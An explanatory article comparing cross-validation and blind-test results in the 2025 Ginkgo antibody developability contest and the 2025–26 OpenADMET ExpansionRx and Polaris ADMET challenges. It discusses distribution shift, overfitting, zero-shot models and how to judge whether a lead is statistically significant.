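In autumn 2025, Ginkgo Datapoints, part of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, ran a contest to predict the laboratory properties of antibodies. For three of the five properties, the winning model did far worse on the blind test set than in cross-validation on the training data.

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind specific targets, and drug companies adapt them as medicines. An antibody that binds its target well can still fail as a drug because cells produce too little of it, it clumps, or it sticks to the wrong molecules. Developers call the properties behind such failures developability. A model that could predict these properties from an antibody's sequence would let a company discard poor candidates before making them.

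### Design of the contest

*Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* (Van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that drew 113 teams from 25 countries. Teams received measurements for 246 clinical antibodies and the sequences of 80 others. The organisers chose the 80 from a public database of antibodies produced by immune systems, so that they varied in sequence, in the inherited (germline) genes they derive from and in the length of an important binding loop. They measured both sets on the same laboratory platform, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the results.

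The score was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between antibody i's predicted and measured rank and n is the number of antibodies. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one.

For cross-validation, the organisers divided the 246 antibodies into five folds. They put antibodies in the same fold if their sequences were at least 90% identical, and gave each fold a similar mix of isotypes, which are versions of the antibody's constant region.

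Ginkgo's rules allowed any outside data and private methods. Teams could resubmit as often as they liked and saw their cross-validation scores within a minute. The organisers scored the blind set only twice, on 13 October and after the November deadline.

### Cross-validation and blind scores

| Property | What the laboratory measured | Winner, cross-validation | Winner, blind set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
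| Hydrophobicity | Time the antibody sticks to a water-repelling column | 0.758 | 0.708 | −0.050 |
| Self-association | Colour shift when antibodies on tiny particles attract each other | 0.653 | 0.356 | −0.297 |
| Polyreactivity | Binding to a mixture of proteins from hamster cells | 0.559 | 0.337 | −0.222 |
| Titer | Amount of antibody the cells produce | 0.640 | 0.310 | −0.330 |
| Thermostability | Temperature of the second step in unfolding | 0.140 | 0.392 | +0.252 |

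The paper's abstract swaps the blind scores for self-association and polyreactivity. The table uses the assignment in the main text, which lists each blind score next to its cross-validation score. The two blind scores differ by only 0.019, far less than the uncertainty in either.

That uncertainty is large because the blind set has only 80 antibodies. For a correlation of 0.356, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.14 to 0.54, which excludes the cross-validation score of 0.653. For hydrophobicity, the interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.80, so the small drop could be due to chance.

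The winners' blind scores are also probably somewhat higher than they would be on a fresh set of 80 similar antibodies, because the organisers chose the winners by those scores. The correlation between a random ranking of 80 antibodies and the measured ranking has a standard deviation of 1/√79, or about 0.11. The best of 100 independent random rankings would therefore average about 0.28, not far below the winning titer score. The real entries were not random or fully independent, but luck probably contributed to every win.

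Luck may also explain part of the rise for thermostability. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest instead that the winning model suited the germline genes in the blind set. Either way, a team choosing between models by cross-validation would probably have rejected the winner. *Guided Generation for Developable Antibodies*, a 2025 paper, reports that a plain regression on a protein language model's features scored 0.20 in cross-validation on the same 246 antibodies, slightly above the winner's 0.140.

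### Why the folds missed the shift

The organisers kept similar antibodies in the same fold, hoping to make cross-validation resemble prediction on new sequences. But few of the 246 antibodies are close relatives. Kokh (2026), in *Multi-Assay Antibody Developability Prediction with Shared Structure-Language Representations*, grouped them by a slightly different measure of similarity and found 222 clusters, with 88% of the antibodies in a cluster of their own. Folds built from such clusters are therefore almost the same as random folds.

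The blind antibodies were less similar to the training set than the training clusters were to each other. Van Niekerk and colleagues report a median sequence identity of 60.8% between training and blind antibodies, compared with 64.5% between training clusters and 68.3% within them. The gap between 60.8% and 64.5% is about eight mutations per pair. The blind antibodies also varied more among themselves, with a median identity of 59.9%.

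Sequence identity is a poor guide to developability. Van Niekerk and colleagues measured how well sequence similarity matched similarity in the five properties, on a scale where 1 is a high match. They found 0.18 for the training set and 0.22 for the blind set, and the blind-set score was no better than chance. Antibodies with similar sequences can behave differently, so folds that separate sequences do not necessarily separate the causes of good and bad behaviour.

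The sets also differ in ways that no division of the training data could reproduce. Companies had already selected the clinical antibodies for development, whereas the blind ones came from natural immune repertoires. The training set mixes three isotypes, but every blind antibody is IgG1. If isotype affects a measurement, a model can use it to rank antibodies within a mixed cross-validation fold but not within the blind set. A team could check whether this happened by calculating its cross-validation score on the IgG1 antibodies alone.

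Stricter cross-validation folds can reveal earlier that a model will score lower on new antibodies, but not for every property. Kokh pooled measurements from 29 sources, which included many near-identical antibodies, and compared random folds with folds that kept whole clusters together. For self-association, the best model scored 0.64 with random folds and 0.52 with the stricter ones. A simpler version of the model scored 0.50 with the stricter folds and 0.43 on the contest's 80 antibodies. For polyreactivity, the stricter folds made little difference, but the score fell from 0.62 in cross-validation to 0.40 on the 80 contest antibodies.

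Kokh points to a different cause for polyreactivity. The blind antibodies' values reached only about 0.45, compared with 1.0 in the pooled training data, so the model had to rank antibodies in the range where the assay distinguishes them least. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose each prediction is the true value plus an independent error. If the errors and the true values have the same standard deviation, the Pearson correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation of the true values is halved and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. Some of the drop for polyreactivity may therefore reflect which antibodies were in the blind set, although van Niekerk and colleagues describe the two sets as covering similar ranges.

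### Why hydrophobicity transferred

Van Niekerk and colleagues argue that hydrophobicity depends on features of a single folded molecule, such as which side chains lie on its surface. Those features affect how the antibody binds to a chromatography column in the same way whether it was developed for clinical use or comes from a natural repertoire. Self-association and polyreactivity depend on how the molecule interacts with others, which is harder to calculate from its structure alone.

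Comparisons on the training set support part of this argument. Kokh lists cross-validation scores for a model built on calculated physical properties and for one built on features from AbLang2, an antibody language model. The physical model did better on hydrophobicity (0.65 against 0.46), and the language-model features did better on self-association (0.51 against 0.42). Physical properties are more likely to relate to the measured property in the same way on unfamiliar sequences. If they do, the shift error δ² in the linear example would be small for hydrophobicity. However, the winner of the hydrophobicity category was anonymous, so the method behind the 0.708 is unknown.

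The distinction between single molecules and interactions does not fit every result. Thermostability also depends on a single molecule, but the best blind score was only 0.392. Kokh's model kept most of its accuracy on two interaction tests that were not part of the contest. Its score fell from 0.80 in cross-validation to 0.69 on the 80 antibodies for heparin binding, and from 0.71 to 0.67 for binding to the egg protein ovalbumin.

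Measurement noise also limits how well any model can score. When different laboratories measured the same antibodies, their rankings correlated at 0.98 for hydrophobicity but only 0.68 for self-association. This noise lowers cross-validation and blind scores alike, so it explains the low self-association scores better than it explains the drop from cross-validation to the blind test.

### Overfitting and shift

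Van Niekerk and colleagues attribute the drops to "substantial overfitting" as well as to the difficulty of new sequences. The two causes can be separated by imagining a third test set of new clinical antibodies like those in the training data:

cross-validation − blind = (cross-validation − new clinical) + (new clinical − blind).

The first difference measures overfitting, because a team that tries many models on the same five folds and keeps the best will get a score that is too high even for antibodies of the same kind. The second measures the effect of the shift. The contest had no such third set, so its results give only the sum of the two differences.

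Evidence from other contests suggests that the first difference is often small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits a contest's test data at random into a public part, on which teams see their scores throughout, and a private part that decides the winner, so a gap between scores on the two parts indicates overfitting to the public part rather than distribution shift. Most contests showed little or no overfitting, and even among the best entries the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

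Most of the exceptions had test sets that were very small or not split at random. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, for example, the two parts of the test set came from different people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review, warns that teams can overfit a public leaderboard and shows contests with large gaps, but it chose those contests because their gaps were large.

These findings make shift a likely cause of the antibody results, but they don't rule out overfitting. Each fold held only about 49 antibodies, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against it. The antibody teams also had all the training labels, whereas Kaggle hides the labels of its public test data. The rules allowed outside data too, so a team could have trained its model on another laboratory's measurements of the same clinical antibodies whose properties it was supposed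 to predict.

Comparing the winners with models built with less tuning gives a better idea of how much the winners overfitted. Kokh adjusted only a few settings by hand. The table compares the winners with Kokh's model and the plain regression.

| Property | Plain regression, cross-validation | Kokh, cross-validation | Winner, cross-validation | Kokh, the 80 antibodies | Winner, the 80 antibodies |
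|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.758 | 0.65 | 0.708 |
| Self-association | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.653 | 0.43 | 0.356 |
| Polyreactivity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.559 | 0.40 | 0.337 |
| Titer | 0.17 | – | 0.640 | – | 0.310 |
| Thermostability | 0.20 | – | 0.140 | – | 0.392 |

All the cross-validation scores come from the 246 training antibodies, though not necessarily from the same folds. Kokh's scores on the 80 antibodies are not blind, because Kokh trained on the larger pooled collection and already had access to the answers.

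On self-association and polyreactivity, Kokh's model scored almost as high in cross-validation as the winners and also fell sharply on the 80 antibodies. Such a drop can therefore happen without heavy tuning, and distribution shift probably accounts for most of it. The titer result is more suspicious because the winner's cross-validation score was nearly four times the plain regression's and fell by more than half on the blind set. The winner may have had a much better method, but overfitting or a cue such as isotype could also have raised its cross-validation score.

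Adding more data of the same kind helped little. When Kokh enlarged the training set from 246 antibodies to 771 for hydrophobicity and 382 for polyreactivity, a model using only physical features improved by 0.05 to 0.08. For self-association, the extra data brought no improvement. Kokh concludes that the variety of sequences in the training set limits the model more than the number of measurements does, as would be expected if shift error were larger than sampling error.

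Distribution shift can lower every model's score without changing which one is best. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that image classifiers kept almost the same ranking when researchers tested them on new ImageNet photographs. In such cases, validation still picks a good model, even though it overstates the model's accuracy. The thermostability result suggests that the ranking changed more in the antibody competition.

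A model with a low rank correlation can still be a useful filter. Kokh tested the polyreactivity model on 3,065 antibody fragments from another study, about half of them polyreactive, and it correctly classified 89% of the polyreactive fragments and 86% of the others. Separating the two groups in a set with many clear cases is easier than ranking 80 antibodies that mostly have low values. The pooled training data also included whole antibodies measured in that study, which may have helped.

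### Zero-shot scores for antibodies

In the blind test, models fitted to a small labelled set transferred badly on several properties, but the results do not show that a zero-shot model would have done better. The organisers put existing tools on the leaderboard, including Aggrescan3D, which identifies regions likely to cause clumping, and AntiFold, which scores how well a sequence suits a structure. However, van Niekerk and colleagues show the baseline scores only in a chart and do not discuss how they compare with the winners'.

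Chungyoun and Gray (2025), in *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, tested zero-shot prediction on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, FLAb2, covers 32 studies and more than four million antibodies, most of them measured only for binding. They used 30 AI and physics-based models. For the AI models, the zero-shot score was perplexity,

exp(−(1/L) Σ log pᵢ),

where L is the number of amino acids in the antibody and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the one at position i. Perplexity is low when the sequence looks typical of the proteins in the pretraining data. Using it to predict developability assumes that typical antibodies are also good ones.

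On average, the AI models' scores had no statistically significant correlation with the measurements in 80% of the datasets. No model worked for every property. Chungyoun and Gray also trained small networks on the models' features, using part of each dataset, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best average correlation for each approach.

| Property | Best zero-shot score | Best fitted score |
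|---|---|---|
| Thermostability | 0.45 (Chai-1, a structure predictor) | 0.75 |
| Expression | 0.44 (ESM2, a protein language model) | 0.56 |
| Risk of an immune reaction | 0.34 (ProGen2, a protein language model) | 0.49 |
| Aggregation | 0.29 (electric charge) | 0.66 |
| Polyreactivity | 0.18 (electric charge) | Too little data |
| Behaviour in the body | 0.59 (electric charge) | Too little data |

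Fitting beat zero-shot prediction wherever there was enough data to try it, usually at least 100 measurements. With about 1,000, a network given only the amino acid sequence did as well as one using features from a model with billions of parameters. But each fitted model was tested on antibodies from its own dataset, so these scores are comparable to the contest's cross-validation scores, not its blind test scores. On self-association, the contest winner's score fell by 0.30 from cross-validation to the blind test. Aggregation is the closest property to self-association, and the same drop would reduce its fitted score from 0.66 to 0.36, still slightly above the best zero-shot score. This is only a rough guide, since the antibodies and laboratory tests differ.

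The best zero-shot predictor for three of the six properties was a simple calculation of electric charge, which requires no pretraining. A fitted model can use charge as an input, so a team does not have to choose between the charge calculation and a fitted model. In Kokh's model, the charge of the whole antibody was the most important feature for all eight tests except self-association.

Perplexity seems to work partly because it reflects how close an antibody is to its germline sequence. Antibodies start from germline genes and then acquire mutations, and sequences close to the germline are common in pretraining data. When Chungyoun and Gray controlled for the number of mutations from the germline, protein language models lost 40% of their apparent predictive power on average, compared with 14% for the physics-based methods. After fitting, the predictions depended much less on the number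 of mutations.

A zero-shot score can therefore fail on designed antibodies, which may look unusual but behave well. *Preference-based Antibody Expression Ranking* (2026) tested language models on antibodies that were often synthetic and found that the models' zero-shot scores had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with how well cells produced the antibodies. More pretraining on antibody sequences did not fix this, and adding a layer fitted to a few labels did not reliably help.

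The contest's blind antibodies should suit zero-shot models better, because they came from the same database that developers used to pretrain several antibody language models. However, that pretraining included only antibody sequences, without measurements of developability. The organisers have since published the 80 results, so researchers can now calculate perplexity and charge for the same antibodies and compare them with the winning entries.

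## The 2025–26 drug-property blind challenge

The antibody contest tested models on proteins from a different source than the training set. In the ExpansionRx–OpenADMET challenge, teams had the more routine task of predicting how one company's later compounds would behave from measurements of its earlier ones. The winner trained models on outside data and then fine-tuned them on the company's own data. Without the outside data, its predictions were worse for every property. But another leading team's predictions for two of the nine properties were better without its outside data.

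### The contest

The compounds came from Expansion Therapeutics, a biotechnology company working on RNA-mediated diseases such as myotonic dystrophy. The company ran the contest with OpenADMET, an open-science project, from 27 October 2025 to 19 January 2026, according to Patsnap. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. As with antibodies, a compound that binds well can still fail on these properties, for example because the liver breaks it down too quickly.

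*MolLedger* (2026), which describes a model trained on the data, counts 7,608 compounds and lists nine measurements.

| Property | Measurements | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| LogD | 1 | How a compound divides between an oily liquid and water |
| Kinetic solubility | 1 | How much dissolves before solid starts to form |
| Clearance | 2 (human and mouse liver) | How fast the liver breaks the compound down |
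| Caco-2 permeability | 1 | How fast it crosses a layer of intestinal cells |
| Caco-2 efflux | 1 | How strongly those cells pump it back out |
| Binding | 3 (mouse plasma, brain and muscle) | How much sticks to proteins and tissue instead of staying free |

According to Inductive Bio, which won the challenge, teams had to predict properties for more than 2,250 of the compounds. That leaves about 5,300 for training. The dataset has about 25,000 measurements, so the average compound was measured for only three or four of the nine properties.

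OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* reports more than 370 participants and 4,000 submissions. During the contest, teams saw their scores on part of the test data. The organisers then ranked them by mean absolute error on the full test set.

Chemists use early results to decide what to make next, so later compounds differ in structure and often have better properties. Both the inputs and the range of values therefore changed in the contest. The shift was probably milder than in the antibody contest, because a company's later compounds are usually modifications of its earlier ones.

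### General models without the company's data

For a drug company, a zero-shot prediction comes from a general model that was not trained on any of the company's compounds. OpenADMET's *Latest from our Blog* lists the reliability of such predictions among the questions the challenge raised. The leading entries provide only indirect evidence on this question, because they all used the company's training data.

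The closest thing to a direct test comes from Merck & Co., the American drug company, which placed second. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) summarises a talk by its team. Merck's internal models for LogD had an R² of about 0.9 on later Merck compounds, but only about 0.75 on the challenge's test compounds. R² is the share of the variation that a model explains:

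R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the true values).

The unexplained share of the variance rose from 10% to 25%, but the errors may not have grown. If the standard deviation of LogD was 37% smaller among the challenge compounds than among Merck's, errors of the same size would give an R² of 0.75. The models still predicted LogD far better than the average would have. LogD is a physical property of the compound, so the result may not carry over to properties that depend on living cells or enzymes.

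Language models offer another kind of zero-shot prediction. In *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026), Guo and Ding tested this on 26 properties from other datasets by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write rules linking parts of a molecule to each property. The models first used only general chemical knowledge, then also patterns from the training data. Adding the training data improved many of the scores, but the rules came first in only 3 of 156 comparisons. Older methods such as random forests, which learn from lists of chemical fragments and properties, came first in 74. The language models wrote the rules once and weren't given the test molecules, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would predict if asked about each molecule directly.

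### The winner's method

Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) describes how Inductive Bio built its models:

1. Collect measurements from partner companies, in-house experiments, published papers and patents.
2. Train several graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, on groups of related properties. The model for the two Caco-2 properties, for example, also learned LogD and permeability through another kind of cell.
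3. Fine-tune the networks on the ExpansionRx training compounds.
4. Combine the networks' predictions.

Inductive held out the newest training compounds to choose its training settings, using their ID numbers as a guide to age. This imitates the shift in the test data better than a random split does. Merck used a random split and still came second, perhaps because it made few choices that a misleading validation score could affect. Merck submitted fewer than 20 models and avoided tuning them to the leaderboard. For most properties, its final scores matched or beat its scores during the contest.

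After the contest, Inductive compared its full method with three reduced versions. Removing LogD and acidity as extra training tasks from the permeability and binding models raised their errors. Removing all outside data raised errors further, for all nine properties. Training a separate model for each property, again without outside data, raised errors even more for properties that the other versions had learned in groups.

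Collaborative Drug Discovery reports the direction of these effects but not their size. Inductive found that fine-tuning a broadly trained model beat training on the local data alone, but its comparison leaves out the broadly trained model without fine-tuning, so it does not show how much fine-tuning improved on zero-shot transfer.

EMD Serono (part of the German company Merck KGaA, not Merck & Co.), another leading entrant, also pretrained on broad data and then fine-tuned. It used lower learning rates for the early layers than for the output layers, and used the error on held-out compounds to decide when to stop each run. Both precautions limit how much fine-tuning can damage pretrained features.

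EMD Serono's gains from adding pretraining data shrank beyond about 10 million compounds, and accuracy sometimes fell as labels calculated from quantum mechanics came to dominate the training. The team also found that public data resembled the challenge compounds more closely than its internal data did.

### How far 50 compounds go

The start-up deepmirror, which came fourth, found that outside data helped its solubility predictions only a little when it used the full training set, but clearly helped when it trained on smaller samples. Collaborative Drug Discovery reports that deepmirror's models were already useful with as few as 50 local compounds plus outside data, but does not give the models' error. Inductive also found that adding about 50 local compounds to good outside data noticeably improved predictions.

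Fifty labels can be enough if they are used only to correct an existing model. Suppose a model trained on outside data overestimates solubility by a constant amount, and its errors vary around that amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units. Fifty measurements are enough to estimate the constant with a standard error of 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. Learning from scratch how structure affects solubility takes many more.

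Pretraining on molecular structures alone is a much weaker starting point. In *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, Wijaya and Babaei tested three models pretrained on unlabelled molecules. They froze each model and used its embeddings to predict nine OpenADMET properties from 10 to 1,000 labels. The embeddings gave no meaningful improvement over predicting the training average for every compound until there were at least 100 labels. At every training-set size they did worse than Morgan fingerprints, a much older method that records which small groups of atoms a molecule contains, and the gap widened with more labels.

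The embeddings contained useful information, but it was hard to extract with few labels. Wijaya and Babaei closed most of the gap at small training sizes with partial least squares, which reduces the features to a few combinations that vary with the label. This lowers d, the number of weights the labels have to determine in the linear example. But with the fewest labels, no method beat predicting the training average on any property.

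The 100-label threshold is consistent with deepmirror's result with 50 compounds. The outside data used to train deepmirror's model presumably included solubility measurements, so the model had already learned much of the task, while the frozen models had learned only about structure.

The method applied to the embeddings may also matter. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) fed embeddings and conventional chemical descriptors into pretrained tabular models of the same kind as TabPFN. It suggests that this may work better on small and medium datasets than fine-tuning, which can overfit.

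Fine-tuning a structure-pretrained model can work well when there are thousands of labels. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction*, Xue, Veccham and colleagues (2026) compared five models on the nine ExpansionRx properties, counting how often each was best and how often it was statistically tied with the best.

| Model | Pretrained? | Best | Tied with the best |
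|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive KERMT | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| KERMT | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| Chemprop | No | 2 | 3 |
| KPGT | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| MolCLR | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Xue and colleagues' model, Contrastive KERMT, was best or tied for best on all nine properties. But Chemprop, which was trained only on the labeled data, matched or beat the pretrained models on five of them, while the pretrained MolCLR was in the top group only once. Some versions of Contrastive KERMT were also pretrained on molecules from the test sets, without their measurements. A company could do the same with compounds it has designed but not yet tested.

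### When outside data made predictions worse

Merck's team combined the challenge's training set with about 700,000 of its own compounds and gave the challenge compounds extra weight. Adding the Merck compounds lowered the error for solubility and Caco-2 efflux. But models trained only on the challenge data did better for LogD and Caco-2 permeability.

For LogD, the team suspected that the laboratory tests differed. One method is to shake a compound in a flask with two liquids and measure how much ends up in each. Another method, which apparently caused the mismatch, estimates LogD from how the compound moves through a chromatography column. The summary in Collaborative Drug Discovery mentions no such difference for Caco-2 permeability.

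If two tests give different values for the same compound, combining their results changes the labelling rule. More outside data cannot repair this. Suppose the outside test reads 0.5 log units higher than the local one, and a model with a single LogD output learns from 100,000 outside values and 5,000 local ones. If it minimises squared error, its predictions for compounds typical of both collections will exceed the local values by about

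0.5 × 100,000/(100,000 + 5,000w),

where w is the weight on each local value. With w = 1, the excess is 0.476. Ten times as much outside data raises it to 0.498. Reducing it to 0.05 takes a weight of 180, which leaves the outside data with only a tenth of the total influence. Merck's model minimised absolute error, which replaces the weighted average with a weighted median, but the source with more total weight still has the advantage.

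A model can learn from outside data without adopting its labelling rule. For LogD, deepmirror used models that shared most of the network across data sources but had a separate output for each. It found that each additional source lowered the test error. Inductive fine-tuned on the local data last, which also lets the local values determine the final predictions. This may explain why outside data helped Inductive on the same two properties where it hurt Merck, although the companies also had different data.

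On Caco-2 permeability, Merck's combined model also lost to a fine-tuned version of KERMT that had not trained on Merck's data. Collaborative Drug Discovery takes this as a sign that similar chemistry can matter more than dataset size. KERMT may also have done better because its pretraining tasks come from molecular structure, so they cannot conflict with how a laboratory measures permeability.

Models can lose more accuracy on new assays than on molecules with new core structures. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, summarises a study by Khalil and colleagues that found this pattern using more than 5,000 assays on 167 related receptors. Giving the model information derived from text about each assay helped only modestly on new assays.

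The labelling rule can also change within one company's data. Inductive noticed that many of the first 1,800 or so compounds had solubility values between 50 and 100 micromolar, while the high values among later compounds clustered near 300. The laboratory probably tested concentrations only up to about 100 at first and later raised the limit to 300. If so, a very soluble compound would have received a value of about 100 early on and about 300 later.

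The old limit did not apply to the later compounds in the test set, so models trained on the early values learned the wrong pattern. Inductive replaced early values between 40 and 110 with 250, and deepmirror removed roughly the first 15% of compounds. Both corrections improved predictions for later compounds. Validation on a random sample of the original values could have made the corrections look harmful, because it would have penalised predictions above the old limit.

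### The Polaris antiviral challenge

An earlier contest shows that a team can do well without private data. In the Polaris challenge in early 2025, teams predicted five properties of compounds from a coronavirus drug programme, and the contest drew 39 submissions, according to Polaris' *Unblinded Dataset for the ADMET challenge*. Inductive won with a model that used proprietary data. *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025) describes the second-placed entry, which used only public datasets covering more than 55 prediction tasks.

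This result is encouraging for companies without large archives, but a second-place ranking does not measure how much accuracy the private data added. The entry also may not have been zero-shot, since "public" data could include the measurements the organisers released for training.

The third-placed team combined general and local models differently. *Descriptor-First Approach for ADMET Prediction in the PolarisHub Antiviral Challenge* describes using outputs from ADMET Predictor, an existing software package, as inputs to TabPFN. TabPFN matched or beat CatBoost on every property, with errors up to 44% lower. With this approach, the general model's predictions for the new compounds can be inaccurate, as long as they are related to the true values in a way that can be learned from the local labels.

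### How large a lead has to be

Swain of OpenADMET writes in *Peak Performance or Just Noise?* that the gaps between top entries in challenges like this one are often smaller than the noise in the data. The margin needed to separate a real lead from luck depends on the number of test compounds and on how similar the two models' errors are.

Swain recommends two methods, one of which is the paired bootstrap:

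1. Draw compounds at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. Calculate both models' errors on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat many times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Guo and Ding use 1,000 samples and count a difference only if this range excludes zero. They then correct for the number of comparisons, because 100 comparisons between equally good models would otherwise produce about five apparent winners.

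Comparing the models on the same compounds makes the test more sensitive. Suppose there are 500 test compounds, each model's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 log units, and the two models' absolute errors have a correlation of 0.8. A lead of about 0.017 log units in mean absolute error is then enough to be statistically significant. Treating the two sets of errors as independent would raise the required lead to about 0.037.

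Swain's other method is a permutation test. For each compound, it randomly decides whether to swap the two models' predictions, then recalculates the difference in error. After many repetitions, the share of differences at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Swain warns that people can misuse the ordinary bootstrap to find that one model is better when it isn't. For example, treating 1,000 bootstrap samples from one test set as 1,000 independent experiments can make a tiny difference look significant.

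These tests measure only the luck of which compounds are in the test set. Showing that a method works more generally also requires results on other programmes and properties. Inductive Bio has such results. Its *Inductive Places First in OpenADMET CYP Inhibition Challenge* (2026) announced another win in November, the fourth in a row by the company's count. Repeated wins are harder to attribute to luck, but they do not show how much fine-tuning helped, because Inductive also had private data that most competitors lacked.

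A model can have a statistically clear lead in average error and still be the wrong choice for a company's purpose. According to deepmirror, the best solubility model did well because its developers had optimised it for highly soluble compounds, which were the most common. It was less accurate for poorly soluble compounds, which a chemist would most want to identify before making them.
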